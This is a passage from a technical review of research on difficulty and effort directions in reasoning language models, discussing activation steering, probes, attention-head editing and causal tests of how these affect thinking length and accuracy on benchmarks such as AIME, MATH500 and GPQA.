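| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 6,244 (28.1%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 7,876 (40.2%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
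| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15.4%) | 6,035 (44.3%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,927 (51.6%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266 (17.4%) | 4,696 (44.7%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 6,810 (59.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 7,473 (59.8%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 8,763 (60.2%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

The vector clearly affects more than mathematics. But at the strongest setting towards "easy", all three R1-Distill models in the table score below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on these four-option questions. Thinking too little can reduce a model to guessing, but it shouldn't make it do worse than that. The steered models probably often failed to give a valid answer, so we can't attribute the 32B model's fall from 56 to 17 percent only to thinking less.

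The same value of $\lambda$ also has very different effects on different models. At $\lambda = -0.2$, thinking becomes 95 percent shorter in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but only 20 percent shorter in QwQ-32B, although both have the same architecture. Steering also shortens thinking more than it lengthens it, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B thinking only 24 percent longer at $\lambda = +0.2$.

In the 14B model, steering towards "hard" shortens thinking by 19 percent and leaves accuracy almost unchanged, although the team's account predicts an increase in thinking length. Thinking also shortens when the model writes programs, from 7,299 tokens to 6,494. On a third task, however, the same vector lengthens thinking by more than half, so it isn't a simple length control. Some of its components may lengthen thinking while others shorten it, with the net effect depending on the problem.

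That third task is code execution, in which the model reads a program and predicts its output.

| Model | λ = −0.2 | 0 | +0.15 | +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,972 (26.3%) | 4,682 (8.7%) | 8,660 (1.4%) | 10,482 (0.8%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 281 (61.9%) | 1,626 (79.2%) | 3,701 (80.2%) | 4,688 (80.9%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 347 (68.4%) | 1,428 (91.0%) | 1,967 (89.4%) | 2,198 (89.7%) |
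| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 231 (52.1%) | 1,202 (79.5%) | 2,917 (93.6%) | 3,466 (86.0%) |
| QwQ-32B | 1,054 (93.7%) | 1,682 (99.1%) | 2,522 (98.6%) | 2,927 (98.5%) |

More thinking improves the 32B R1-Distill model by 14 points at its best setting. The 7B model gains less than two points from nearly three times as much thinking. Less thinking triples the 1.5B model's accuracy. Sheng and colleagues looked at the 1.5B model's responses and found that when the responses ran too long, the model tended to stop following the instructions, and some responses hit the length limit before giving an answer. Shorter thinking helped the model finish the task, but that doesn't mean it reasoned better.

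The clearest sign that the vector changes the quality of thinking as well as its length comes from R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This model is more sensitive, so the team used values of $\lambda$ a tenth as large. At $\lambda = -0.02$, thinking on AIME 2024 fell by 6 percent, from 11,050 to 10,366 tokens, but accuracy fell from 39.0 to 26.7 percent. The model lost almost a third of its correct answers, far more than such a small cut in length would normally cause.

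### A difficulty probe in a model without a thinking block

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered along a difficulty direction, but found that pushing towards "easy" made the model more accurate. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with no thinking block or end-of-thinking token. Their steering vector was the weights of a probe for human difficulty, fitted to AMC problems, and they tested multiples of it from −3 to 3 on MATH500. They added the vector during generation, but do not specify the layers or token positions.

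Probe weights are a different kind of difficulty direction from a difference in means. Suppose that two independent numbers in the activation both rise with difficulty. The first is 2 higher on hard problems but has a standard deviation of 2 among problems of equal difficulty. The second is only 1 higher but has a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference in means is $(2, 1)$. A linear probe divides each difference by the variance, because a steady signal is more useful for prediction, so its weights are proportional to

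$$\left(\frac{2}{2^2}, \frac{1}{0.5^2}\right) = (0.5, 4).$$

Steering along the probe's weights would therefore mostly change the second number, perhaps to values it never takes on a real problem. Even if both vectors predict difficulty well, adding one may not have the same effect as adding the other.

Steering towards "easy" shortened responses and raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most of all at a multiple of −3. Steering towards "hard" lengthened responses and mostly lowered accuracy, though a multiple of 1 somewhat raised accuracy on hard problems.

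In one of the paper's examples, the model is given a set of positive numbers that sum to 96, whose squares sum to 144 and whose cubes sum to 216, and must find how many numbers there are. These totals satisfy $144^2 = 96 \times 216$, which is possible only if all the numbers are equal, so each is 1.5 and there are 64 of them. Without steering and at +3, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it ran out of tokens. At −3, it named the relevant inequality, referred to Python code and answered 64.

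Much of the improvement seems to come from avoiding loops like this one, which can greatly increase average length. In an invented example, normal responses take 600 tokens and 20 percent of responses loop until they reach a limit of 3,000, so the average is 1,080 tokens. If steering halves the number of loops, the average drops by 22 percent, to 840, even though normal responses stay the same length. Accuracy also rises, because a response stuck in a loop never reaches an answer.

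Steering towards "easy" also made the model write more Python code. This change of method could itself affect both length and accuracy. Lugoloobi and Russell note that reinforcement learning also increased code writing in the same model, and suggest that the two increases may share a mechanism. They warn that the steering effects may be specific to this model.

Lugoloobi's and Sheng's results both link "easy" with shorter output, but the output got shorter in different ways. One model mostly stopped repeating itself, while the others often stopped before finishing the work.

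### An effort direction cleaned of confounds

*Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to change effort without changing the difficulty estimate. It finds the direction that separates the activations for prompts that call for more deliberation from those for prompts that call for less. This raw direction, $v$, has its own confounds. The activations may also differ because a request to think fast is an instruction to obey and has a certain tone.

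The study removes these confounds with a nullspace projection. For a single confound direction $c$ of length 1, the formula is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot c)\,c.$$

This subtracts the part of $v$ along $c$ and leaves the part perpendicular to it. With several confounds, the projection removes the part of $v$ that lies in their span. The study does this for directions associated with instruction following and style.

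Steering against the cleaned direction reduced thinking by up to 22 percent on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond, and by less on code generation. Accuracy stayed within about 1 percent in most settings. Sheng's difficulty vector lowered accuracy much more for a similar reduction in thinking. On GPQA-Diamond, at one of the settings in the table above, it cut the thinking of both 32B models by about 20 percent, and accuracy fell by 11 points in the R1-Distill model and 12 in QwQ-32B. The comparison isn't exact, because 22 percent is the largest reduction in the newer study and its models and settings may differ. Still, the larger drop in accuracy is what one would expect if the hard-minus-easy vector also disturbs things the model needs to solve the problem.

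The study also concludes that effort and difficulty occupy separable parts of activation space. A geometric test found no sign that the cleaned direction overlaps with the structure that encodes difficulty. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because subtracting prompts that pose the same problems removes difficulty by design, and unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors in 3,584 dimensions, the size of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's activations, typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.02$.

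Perpendicular directions can also interact, because the later layers of a transformer are not linear. A functional test would add the effort direction, then check whether a difficulty probe at a later layer still gives the same ratings and whether the model still thinks longer on harder problems. If both held, an operator could reduce effort without making the model misjudge how hard the problem is.

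The newer study also differs from Sheng's in finding that problems ordered by complexity form a U rather than a straight line when the activations are reduced to their main dimensions of variation. If the U were pronounced, the vector from the easiest problems to the middling ones would point in a clearly different direction from the vector from the easiest to the hardest. Sheng's cosines of 0.99 make that unlikely, at least for the averages of the MATH levels. The probe results don't show which shape is more typical. The newer study's non-linear probe classifies complexity better than chance, but linear probes in other work already rank problems very well.

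*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* uses a vector to move the model between fast and slow thinking, and a separate real-time estimate of difficulty to decide when to apply it. The model can then process easy steps quickly and spend more analysis on complex ones. A fixed effort vector can't adjust to difficulty in this way because it is applied at the same strength to every problem.

### Directions taken from long and short thinking

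A third approach compares long chains of thought with short ones, without using difficulty labels or requests. In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) collected R1-Distill models' responses to 1,000 GSM8K problems and kept those with more than 1,000 thinking tokens or fewer than 100. They fed each problem and its chain of thought back into the model, averaged the activations over all the thinking tokens, and subtracted the short group's mean from the long group's. They did this at two points in every layer, after the attention heads and at the end of the layer.

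The resulting direction mixes several differences between long and short chains. It may include difficulty, because longer chains probably belong to harder problems on average. Longer chains also contain more checking and rereading, and their tokens are much further from the prompt. The average position of a thinking token is below 50 in the short chains and above 500 in the long ones.

The team added this direction at all layers, scaled by values from −0.08 to 0.08, and tested the models on 200 GSM8K problems and 140 of the hardest MATH problems. Positive values lengthened thinking and negative values shortened it in all three models. Shorter thinking always lowered accuracy. Longer thinking raised GSM8K accuracy by about 10 percentage points in R1-Distill-Llama-8B but lowered it by about 10 in the 1.5B model, and it did not consistently improve accuracy on the MATH problems. When the team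 steered one layer at a time, the middle layers had the largest effect.

A cleaner comparison uses long and short reasoning about the same question, so that difficulty and topic are the same for both. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, computed a vector from one such pair. It could lengthen or shorten R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's thinking on GSM8K, reportedly without loss of accuracy. The two examples in a single pair also differ in wording and style, and the vector could reflect those differences too. But the result shows that a vector can control thinking length even if difficulty didn't vary in the comparison used to compute it.

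*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) steers the model's activations towards or away from the region they reach as it finishes reasoning. This changes how soon the model stops, and needs no estimate of difficulty or effort. Accuracy changed by about 1 percent at steering strengths up to 0.4, and fewer than 1 percent of outputs fell into loops at strengths up to 0.5. Beyond about 0.8, the extra length no longer came from meaningful reasoning. Token counts alone don't show this failure, so some of the longest responses in Sheng's experiments may also contain repetition.

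### Editing the heads behind very short thinking

Sun's team used its direction to change the model permanently. Across the R1-Distill models, responses with unusually short thinking were often less accurate than average, although they might be expected to come from the easiest problems. The team looked for attention heads that contribute to short thinking. It averaged each head's output over the short chains of thought and measured how far that average pointed towards "short". Only a few heads scored highly, and most of them were in the middle layers.

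The edit changes the matrix $W$ through which such a head writes to the residual stream. With $\hat{v}$ as the length direction, scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

$$W' = W\left(I - \hat{v}\hat{v}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Whatever the head computes, its output no longer has any component along $\hat{v}$. Unlike steering, which adds the same vector on every problem, the edit has a large effect only where the head would have written strongly along that direction. It also works both ways, since a head that can no longer push towards shorter thinking can't push towards longer thinking either.

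In the published version, Sun and colleagues edit about 4 percent of the heads, which changes 0.2 percent of the model's parameters. Accuracy on the responses with the shortest thinking rises by 6.39 percentage points, and overall accuracy by 3.34. An earlier version edited about 2 percent of the heads and reported gains of 5.44 and 2.43 points. Its detailed results, averaged over ten runs, show where the overall gain came from:

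| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +4.2 | +6.7 | +2.7 |
| MMLU elementary mathematics | +17.7 | +0.1 | +1.5 |
| MATH, level 1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| MATH, level 5 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| MATH500 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

These 15 changes average out to the reported 2.43 points, but almost half of that comes from one entry, the 1.5B model on elementary mathematics. The team found that the unedited model sometimes wrote out an answer to a multiple-choice question instead of choosing an option. Without that entry, the average gain is 1.3 points. Most of the rest comes from GSM8K, the dataset whose training problems were used to derive the direction. On the three sets of MATH problems, the average gain is only 0.4 points.

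The edit lengthened the shortest chains of thought. In the 8B model, the shortest 5 percent on MATH500 grew from an average of 160 to 305 tokens, and accuracy within that group rose from 82.0 to 92.8 percent. Thinking length over all responses changed by less than 4 percent in the two larger models and fell by 6.7 percent in the smallest, so the edit was more selective than steering at every layer.

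Accuracy on the shortest responses is hard to compare before and after the edit because the edit changes which problems are in that group. If the edited model uses 2,000 tokens on a problem it previously answered wrongly after 150, that problem leaves the group, and the group's accuracy rises even if the new answer is also wrong. Comparing the same problems before and after the edit would show how many of those wrong answers the extra thinking corrected.

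## Whether the encoding is a cause or only a readout

Adding a hard-minus-easy vector to a model's activations can change how long the model thinks, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses an estimate of difficulty to determine how long it thinks. The encoding could be a by-product of reading the problem that a probe can detect but that has no effect on when the model stops thinking.

### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

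A causal claim has to pass three tests. Changing the encoding while the problem stays the same must change thinking length (sufficiency). Removing the encoding must break the link between difficulty and length (necessity). Other changes of equal size must not have these effects (specificity).

Necessity concerns the link, not the average length. If the average thinking length at difficulty $b$ is $a + sb$, removing the encoding should bring the slope $s$ towards zero. A model that thinks 500 tokens less on every problem has the same slope as before. Subtracting a fixed vector, as Sheng and colleagues did, is therefore not a removal, because it shifts easy and hard problems by the same amount and leaves the differences between them in place. Removal means giving every problem the same reading along the difficulty direction $d$ (scaled to length 1):

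$$h' = h - \big((h - \bar{h}) \cdot d\big)\,d,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over all problems.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give an example from another task that does well on all three tests. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after each move in a list. They then edited the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 percent of cases under one set of rules and 91 percent under another, compared with about 2 percent after random edits with the same number of dimensions. Under the first set of rules, cutting a single attention link removed 94 percent of the effect.

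When the team changed the upcoming move, the result of the edit changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state and not just an answer. Comparable evidence for difficulty would be an edit that made the model both think longer and rate the problem as harder when asked.

Random vectors are the usual control for specificity, but they are a weak one, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little effect on the output. When Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen model on a simple language task, several other structured directions of the same size also worked. For thinking length, a better control would be a vector for the difference between two topics, or between long and short prompts, scaled to the size of the difficulty vector.

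### What steering throughout generation leaves open

Sheng's team added its vector at every layer and every token, including each token of the thinking block. At the last layer, this can change the chance of stopping without any contribution from the prompt. Apart from a normalisation step, the logit of the end-of-thinking token is the product $u \cdot h$ of the final activation and a fixed vector $u$ that belongs to that token. Steering turns it into

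$$u \cdot (h + \lambda r) = u \cdot h + \lambda\,(u \cdot r).$$

If $u \cdot r$ is negative, a positive $\lambda$ lowers the logit at every step, and thinking gets longer even if no thinking token attends to the end of the prompt. A negative product would not be surprising, because the team measured $r$ at the token that opens the thinking block, where the model may already be slightly more likely to close the block for an easy problem than for a hard one.

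The experiment shows that steering the model along this direction while it thinks is enough to change how long it thinks, but not that a difficulty estimate made at the prompt has this effect. It is also unclear whether the effect is specific to this direction, because Sheng and colleagues do not report steering with random vectors for comparison.

A steering vector can also work without recreating anything the model does naturally. Shih and colleagues tested this with two tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between the activations with and without the task. When they were scaled down to the natural size, they had very little effect. Sheng's additions, which accumulate over dozens of layers, may be similarly oversized.

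### Swapping only the prompt activations

A cleaner experiment would change only the activations at the end of the prompt. The researcher runs an easy problem and a hard one and saves the activations at the template's suffix, which has the same tokens in both prompts. The researcher then reruns the easy problem with the hard problem's suffix activations swapped in, and lets the model generate without further edits. Because the problem's text is the same in both runs of the easy problem, any change in reasoning length must start from the swapped activations. The change in those activations is also of natural size, since it equals the difference between the two original prompts.

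Let $L(x, y)$ be the average thinking length on problem $x$ with suffix activations from problem $y$. The share of the gap in length that the suffix activations carry is

$$\frac{L(\text{easy}, \text{hard}) - L(\text{easy}, \text{easy})}{L(\text{hard}, \text{hard}) - L(\text{easy}, \text{easy})}.$$

Suppose a model normally uses 1,000 tokens on the easy problem and 5,000 on the hard one. If it uses 1,800 on the easy problem after the swap, the share is 800 of the 4,000-token difference, or 20 percent. The reverse swap, which gives the hard problem the easy problem's activations, would show how much of the extra thinking depends on the activations it replaces.

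Several details decide whether the result means anything:

- The suffix activations also carry the topic and perhaps parts of the other problem, so the model might simply become confused. Swaps between problems of equal difficulty would show how much length changes for that reason. A narrower swap, $h' = h + \big((h_{\text{donor}} - h) \cdot d\big)\,d$, transfers only the reading along the difficulty direction.
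- The last suffix token directly determines the probabilities of the first thinking token, which has a large effect of its own. In the first-word experiment by Liu and colleagues, changing a word that usually leads to short thinking to "Okay" raised the remaining thinking on grade-school problems from 48 to 510 tokens in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, though only from 43 to 75 in the 7B version. Running the swap with and without a fixed first word would separate this route from later attention to the suffix.
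- A swap at one layer may fail because the layers above it can read the unchanged problem again. In the verb and translation tasks, replacing one layer's activation gave less than 2 percent of the improvement that Shih and colleagues got by replacing it at that layer and all later ones.

No published study seems to have made this swap between easy and hard problems and measured thinking length, but researchers have used the same technique for other questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes an activation from a run with a chain of thought, puts it at the last position of a prompt that asks for a direct answer to the same question, then lets the model respond. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) replaces the final prompt activation with one from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly. It counts the swap as a success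 only if the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a tempting shortcut rises by a factor of more than 2.7 when the constraint applies, and changes by no more than that factor when it doesn't. It also tests shuffled donors. A study of thinking length could adopt the same rule, checking that length changes little when the donor problem is as hard as the original.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment on length. A transformer stores two sets of vectors, called keys and values, for every token in a prompt. The keys affect how much later tokens attend to that position, and the values are what those tokens receive from it. The team edited the final prompt token's keys and values once, in every layer, and then let the model write. The edit could affect later tokens only through attention.

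| Model | Average output, no edit | "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt | One edit at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 74 | 195 | 294 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 100 | 168 | 225 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 122 | 162 | 291 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 160 | 181 | 285 |
| Phi-4-mini | 108 | 211 | 329 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 156 | 175 | 297 |

A single edit at the end of the prompt made outputs 1.8 to 4 times as long, so the values there can in principle influence length without steering during generation. But the vector came from comparing prompts whose worked examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only answers, so it represents a way of answering, like an effort direction. The models are also conventional ones that write a few hundred tokens. Finally, the edit was larger than natural. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was highest when the edit moved the values by about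 six times the average difference between the two sets of prompts.

The edit may have affected the response mainly by changing its first few words. When Belitsky and colleagues used vectors for particular reasoning styles, the responses steered towards analogies all began with "Just like". Once the model has written such words, they can shape the rest of the response without further influence from the edited position.

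Liu and colleagues' method can show where in the thinking an early change has its effect. They kept the original first word but, at the few positions most sensitive to it, sampled the next token from the probabilities that a different first word would have produced. This alone changed thinking length substantially. The same procedure with swapped prompt activations would show whether an early estimate matters throughout the thinking or only at its start.

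### Interventions on the difficulty direction

Gjølbye and colleagues ran four tests of whether a difficulty direction causes the correlation between a problem's difficulty and the directness of the activation path during thinking, after correcting directness for length. The tests therefore concern the path's shape, not its length. All four used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and one also used the matching instruct model as a comparison.

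The first test projected the difficulty direction out of the saved activations and recalculated the correlation. For the reasoning model, the correlation changed by no more than 0.02 percent at any of five layers, in code or in mathematics, and removing random directions had similarly small effects. This result was almost guaranteed because each activation has 3,584 dimensions. Removing one typical dimension takes away about 1/3,584 of the squared distance between two points, which shortens the distance by about 0.014 percent. Directness is one distance divided by another, so it barely changes when both shrink by nearly the same proportion. The test shows that the path's movement is not concentrated along the difficulty direction, but not whether the estimate helped to produce the path.

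The second test repeated the removal until a linear probe could barely predict difficulty from the activations. This took three rounds in code, where the share of variance the probe explained fell from 0.215 to 0.012, and six in mathematics, where it fell from 0.295 to 0.017. The correlation with directness barely changed, moving from 0.4829 to 0.4828 in code and from 0.1734 to 0.1737 in mathematics.

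Neither procedure can test whether the encoding affects thinking length. The team applied both to activations saved from finished responses and did not run the model again, so the length could not change.

The third test was a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between two variables passes through a third. Here the two variables were difficulty and directness, and the third was the difficulty that a probe predicts from the prompt activations. The estimated share was −38 percent in code and −137 percent in mathematics. Under the usual definition, a negative share means that the association gets stronger once the analysis controls for the probe's prediction.

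Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that the prompt encoding does not mediate the link, but the estimates are too unstable to support this firmly. A related ratio compares the variance explained by predicted difficulty with that explained by measured difficulty. Its 95 percent interval runs from 0.001 to 3.159 in code and from 0.75 to 371 in mathematics. In mathematics, the association to be explained is small, so minor fluctuations become very large percentages.

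Only the fourth test changed a running model. At one layer, the team added up to three standard deviations of the difficulty direction at every step of the thinking block. It did the same with a random direction and with a direction perpendicular to the difficulty direction. The table gives results for programming problems.

| Direction | Correlation at −3 | At 0 | At +3 | Thinking tokens at −3 | At 0 | At +3 |
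|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.420 | 0.526 | 0.355 | 39,490 | 39,279 | 39,942 |
| Random | 0.351 | 0.372 | 0.318 | 40,248 | 40,531 | 40,188 |
| Perpendicular | 0.441 | 0.324 | 0.451 | 38,197 | 38,894 | 39,632 |

Thinking length stayed within about 5 percent at all nine strengths, and the difficulty direction had no more effect than the controls. The middle columns show how noisy the correlation is. Nothing is added at a strength of zero, so the three rows repeat the same experiment, yet their correlations range from 0.324 to 0.526. With this much noise, only a large effect on the path's shape would have been visible.

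The length result is more precise, and taken alone it counts against the idea that this direction controls length. But the team fitted the direction after removing the linear effect of response length, so it captures only the part of difficulty that isn't linearly related to length. This makes it a poor choice for testing whether the difficulty encoding controls length.

The reported lengths average about 40,000 tokens, although the paper gives a limit of 32,768 for its responses. The steering runs must have used a different limit or a different way of counting. If many responses reached a limit, the vector could not have made those responses longer.

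These results are compatible with Sheng's. Sheng and colleagues used a mean difference that still contained everything related to length, added it at all layers and token positions, and saw large effects. Gjølbye and colleagues used a probe direction with the linear effect of length removed, added it at one layer, and saw no effect. Changing one of these choices at a time could show which one matters.

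### A property that probes can read but steering barely changes

A direction that predicts a model's behaviour does not necessarily control it. Jia and Mu (2026) found this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* for a different property, how much an answer depends on the written reasoning. To measure this, they altered one step in correct chains of thought, cut off everything after it, and made the model continue. The model sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it, and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9 percent of cases on grade-school mathematics and 40.9 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

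Probes on the model's activations could tell these outcomes apart fairly well. The best one was 86.2 percent accurate at identifying cases in which the model followed the error. However, these accuracy figures depend on the quality of the labels. Another probe, which identified cases in which the model ignored the error, was 79.4 percent accurate against labels from a language model. On a small set of human labels, its accuracy was 66.7 percent, compared with 60.6 percent for always guessing "ignored".

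Jia and Mu then steered along the direction of an error-following probe in 11,556 generations, with four random directions as controls. None of the 726 cases in which the model had ignored the error changed type, and the probe direction did no better than the random ones. Steering along eight probe directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed 14 of the 57 error-following cases (about 25 percent). An alternative set of eight directions, built mainly from the variation among error-following cases, had less effect.

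The study doesn't measure thinking length, and Gemma-2-9B isn't a reasoning model, but the study is relevant because the same activations gave a good readout and almost no control. Some control appeared when the intervention covered more dimensions, so a failure with one direction doesn't rule out control.

### The case for a causal role

Supporters of a causal role can reply that these experiments edited the wrong direction, since a probe's weights and a mean difference can point in quite different directions. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) makes a related point about probes for correct answers, noting that even a direction that plays a part in the model's reasoning may not be the best one for steering. It also trains a vector directly to produce the right answer, as a comparison. A vector could likewise be trained to change thinking length, but success would show only that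 some vector controls length, which Sheng's experiments have already shown.

Choosing a different kind of direction doesn't always help. Kirin tried seven methods to make a model answer correctly more often, including probe weights, a mean difference and three trained adapters. None consistently improved accuracy on new questions. The steering did have an effect, which grew with its strength and lasted about 32 tokens, but a difficulty estimate made at the prompt would have to affect thinking for thousands of tokens.

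A model may also hold several copies of its difficulty estimate. If later layers averaged ten equally good copies, removing one would reduce the effect of difficulty on thinking length by only a tenth. A necessity test that removed a single direction would then show little effect, even though the model relied on the estimate.

The state-tracking experiment by Shih and colleagues shows that this can happen in practice. Under the second set of rules, the model clearly used the edited state, but no single component accounted for more than 24 percent of the effect. The team had to cut four attention links together to remove 69 percent of it. A researcher who cut only one link might have concluded that the state hardly mattered.

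Repeated removal, as in Gjølbye's second test, is a good way to handle the problem of copies if the researcher applies it while the model runs. It would have to cover every layer at the suffix tokens, because a later layer could otherwise rebuild the estimate from the problem's text. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of any change comes from general damage. The main outcome to measure is the slope between difficulty and thinking length.

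If the slope survived this removal, and swapping the whole suffix between easy and hard problems didn't change thinking length either, the model could still be making a new estimate of difficulty from the problem's words as it thinks. Difficulty might then influence when it stops thinking, but the estimate that probes find at the end of the prompt would be only a readout.

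## Overthinking and underthinking as errors of estimate or of stopping

When a reasoning model thinks for too long or too briefly, its estimate of the problem's difficulty may be wrong, or the estimate may be right and the model may still stop at the wrong time. A better early estimate would help only in the first case.

### Four possible faults

Take 2 + 3, on which QwQ-32B-Preview had the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901, and an AIME problem whose answer is 211. Four faults could lead to the wrong amount of thinking:

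- The early estimate is wrong.
- The estimate is right about human difficulty, but the model needs to know how hard the problem is for itself.
- The estimate is right, but it has no influence when the model decides whether to stop.
- Something that comes up during thinking, such as a surprising result, prolongs it.

The table shows what a difficulty probe should read in each case.

| Fault | 2 + 3 | AIME problem |
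|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate | Hard, so the model thinks too long | Easy, so the model stops too early |
| Human difficulty instead of model difficulty | Easy on both scales, so this fault can't explain long thinking | Hard for people, so even a model that always solves it thinks at length |
| Estimate ignored | Easy throughout, yet the model keeps checking | Hard throughout, yet the model stops early |
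| Prolonged during thinking | Easy at the end of the prompt, perhaps harder once a doubt appears | Hard at the end of the prompt, with extra thinking after an unexpected result |

A difficulty probe can easily miss a wrong estimate. Researchers fit it to the true difficulty labels, so if a model encoded every simple sum as moderately hard, the probe would learn that this encoding means "easy". It can reveal an error only when the model encodes a problem differently from others of the same difficulty. A length probe learns how long the model usually thinks, so it could correctly predict long thinking on 2 + 3 under three of the four faults without showing which one was responsible. Telling the faults apart requires both probes, applied before and during the thinking.

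The main evidence for the human-difficulty fault is that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that students find hard, including many that it nearly always solves. But it may write more because those problems need more steps.

### Signs of a wrong estimate

Sheng and colleagues argue that models misallocate thinking on easy tasks. They steered models towards "easy" on 100 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on the level 1 problems in MATH500. Thinking became much shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same. A sample of 100 MMLU questions is too small to reliably detect a drop of two or three points, but much of the models' usual thinking on these tasks was clearly unnecessary.

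This doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. The team added its vector throughout generation, which could remove redundant thinking whatever its cause. The encoding also seems to place level 1 problems correctly, since the average activations for levels 2 to 5 lie progressively further along the difficulty direction. Yet the models think too long even on level 1 problems. Because the internal scale has no units, we can't distinguish a model that overrates every problem's difficulty equally from one that thinks too long at every rating.

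The same team proposes using its length probe to detect overthinking before it begins, so that an operator could send the prompt to a cheaper model. The probe predicted much longer thinking for instructions altered to provoke overthinking, but the added text itself may explain this. The team had fitted the probe to mathematics problems, which are very different from the altered instructions, so the unfamiliar text may have raised its predictions. The higher predictions would also be correct if the additions gave the model more to work through. Harmless additions of the same length would be a useful control.

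An accurate forecast that a model will think for a long time doesn't show that it will overthink, because the problem may be hard enough to need that much thinking. Detecting overthinking also requires predicting how much thinking the problem needs.

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* gives behavioural evidence that models misjudge hard problems. It compares an R1-Distill model with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, another reasoning model of the same size. A problem counts as easy for a model if the model solves it in all ten attempts, and hard if it solves it in none. The table gives average response lengths on MATH.

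| Problems | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 1,691 | 2,323 |
| Easy only for DeepScaleR | 2,833 | 4,012 |
| Easy only for R1-Distill | 2,962 | 3,126 |
| Hard only for DeepScaleR | 5,240 | 5,412 |
| Hard only for R1-Distill | 6,646 | 7,387 |
| Hard for both | 5,846 | 6,500 |

Both models write more as problems get harder, up to a point. But they write less on problems that neither can solve than on problems that only R1-Distill fails to solve. The paper concludes that models sometimes fail to recognise the hardest problems.

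The data allow other explanations. Responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens and averaged 7,387, so many of them probably reached the limit. A problem that neither model solves may also be one where a model quickly reaches a plausible wrong answer. In that case, the model would stop early even if the prompt activations encoded the problem as very hard.

### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

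The most detailed evidence that events during thinking can prolong it concerns guesses at the answer, not estimates of difficulty. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a model makes a quick guess when it reads a question and, if its reasoning then leads to a different answer, keeps checking.

To observe the guess, the team closed the thinking block immediately and sampled 64 direct answers to each question. On the AIME problem above, DeepSeek-R1's direct answers were between 15 and 25, far from 211. The team measured how far the guesses were from the model's answer after full thinking or, for multiple-choice questions, what share of the guesses disagreed with that answer. It then split the questions in half by the size of this deviation and compared the two halves.

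Responses were 15 to 43 percent longer for the half of the problems with larger deviations, across three models and five datasets of letter-counting, logic and AIME problems. The letter-counting results come from thousands of words. On AIME, each half has only 15 problems, and five of the six differences are smaller than two standard errors. The AIME measure also depends on the size of the answer, since a guess of 20 is much further from 900 than from 30.

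Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer thinking. Dang and colleagues reply that the models generally took about as long to reach a first answer whether the deviation was large or small, so the extra thinking came afterwards. The check is reasonable, but in DeepSeek-R1's results on the logic questions, the group with the smallest deviations also reached an answer sooner.

In one of two interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the team deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer, then let the model continue.

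| Dataset | Tokens before first answer | Total tokens | Total with question deleted | Reduction after first answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 259 | 541 | 453 | 31% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 245 | 1,082 | 783 | 36% | 73.4% → 72.9% |
| KnowLogic (logic) | 4,922 | 6,321 | 5,858 | 33% | 27.2% → 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 5,023 | 10,796 | 7,706 | 54% | 63.3% → 66.7% |
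| AIME 2025 | 4,323 | 13,429 | 10,303 | 34% | 36.7% → 46.7% |

The accuracy gains on AIME are one and three problems, and the team attributes them mostly to responses that would otherwise have looped. Deleting the question also narrowed the gap between large and small deviations, from 43 to 13 percent on AIME 2024. Several existing methods for reducing overthinking shortened responses but left most of that gap.

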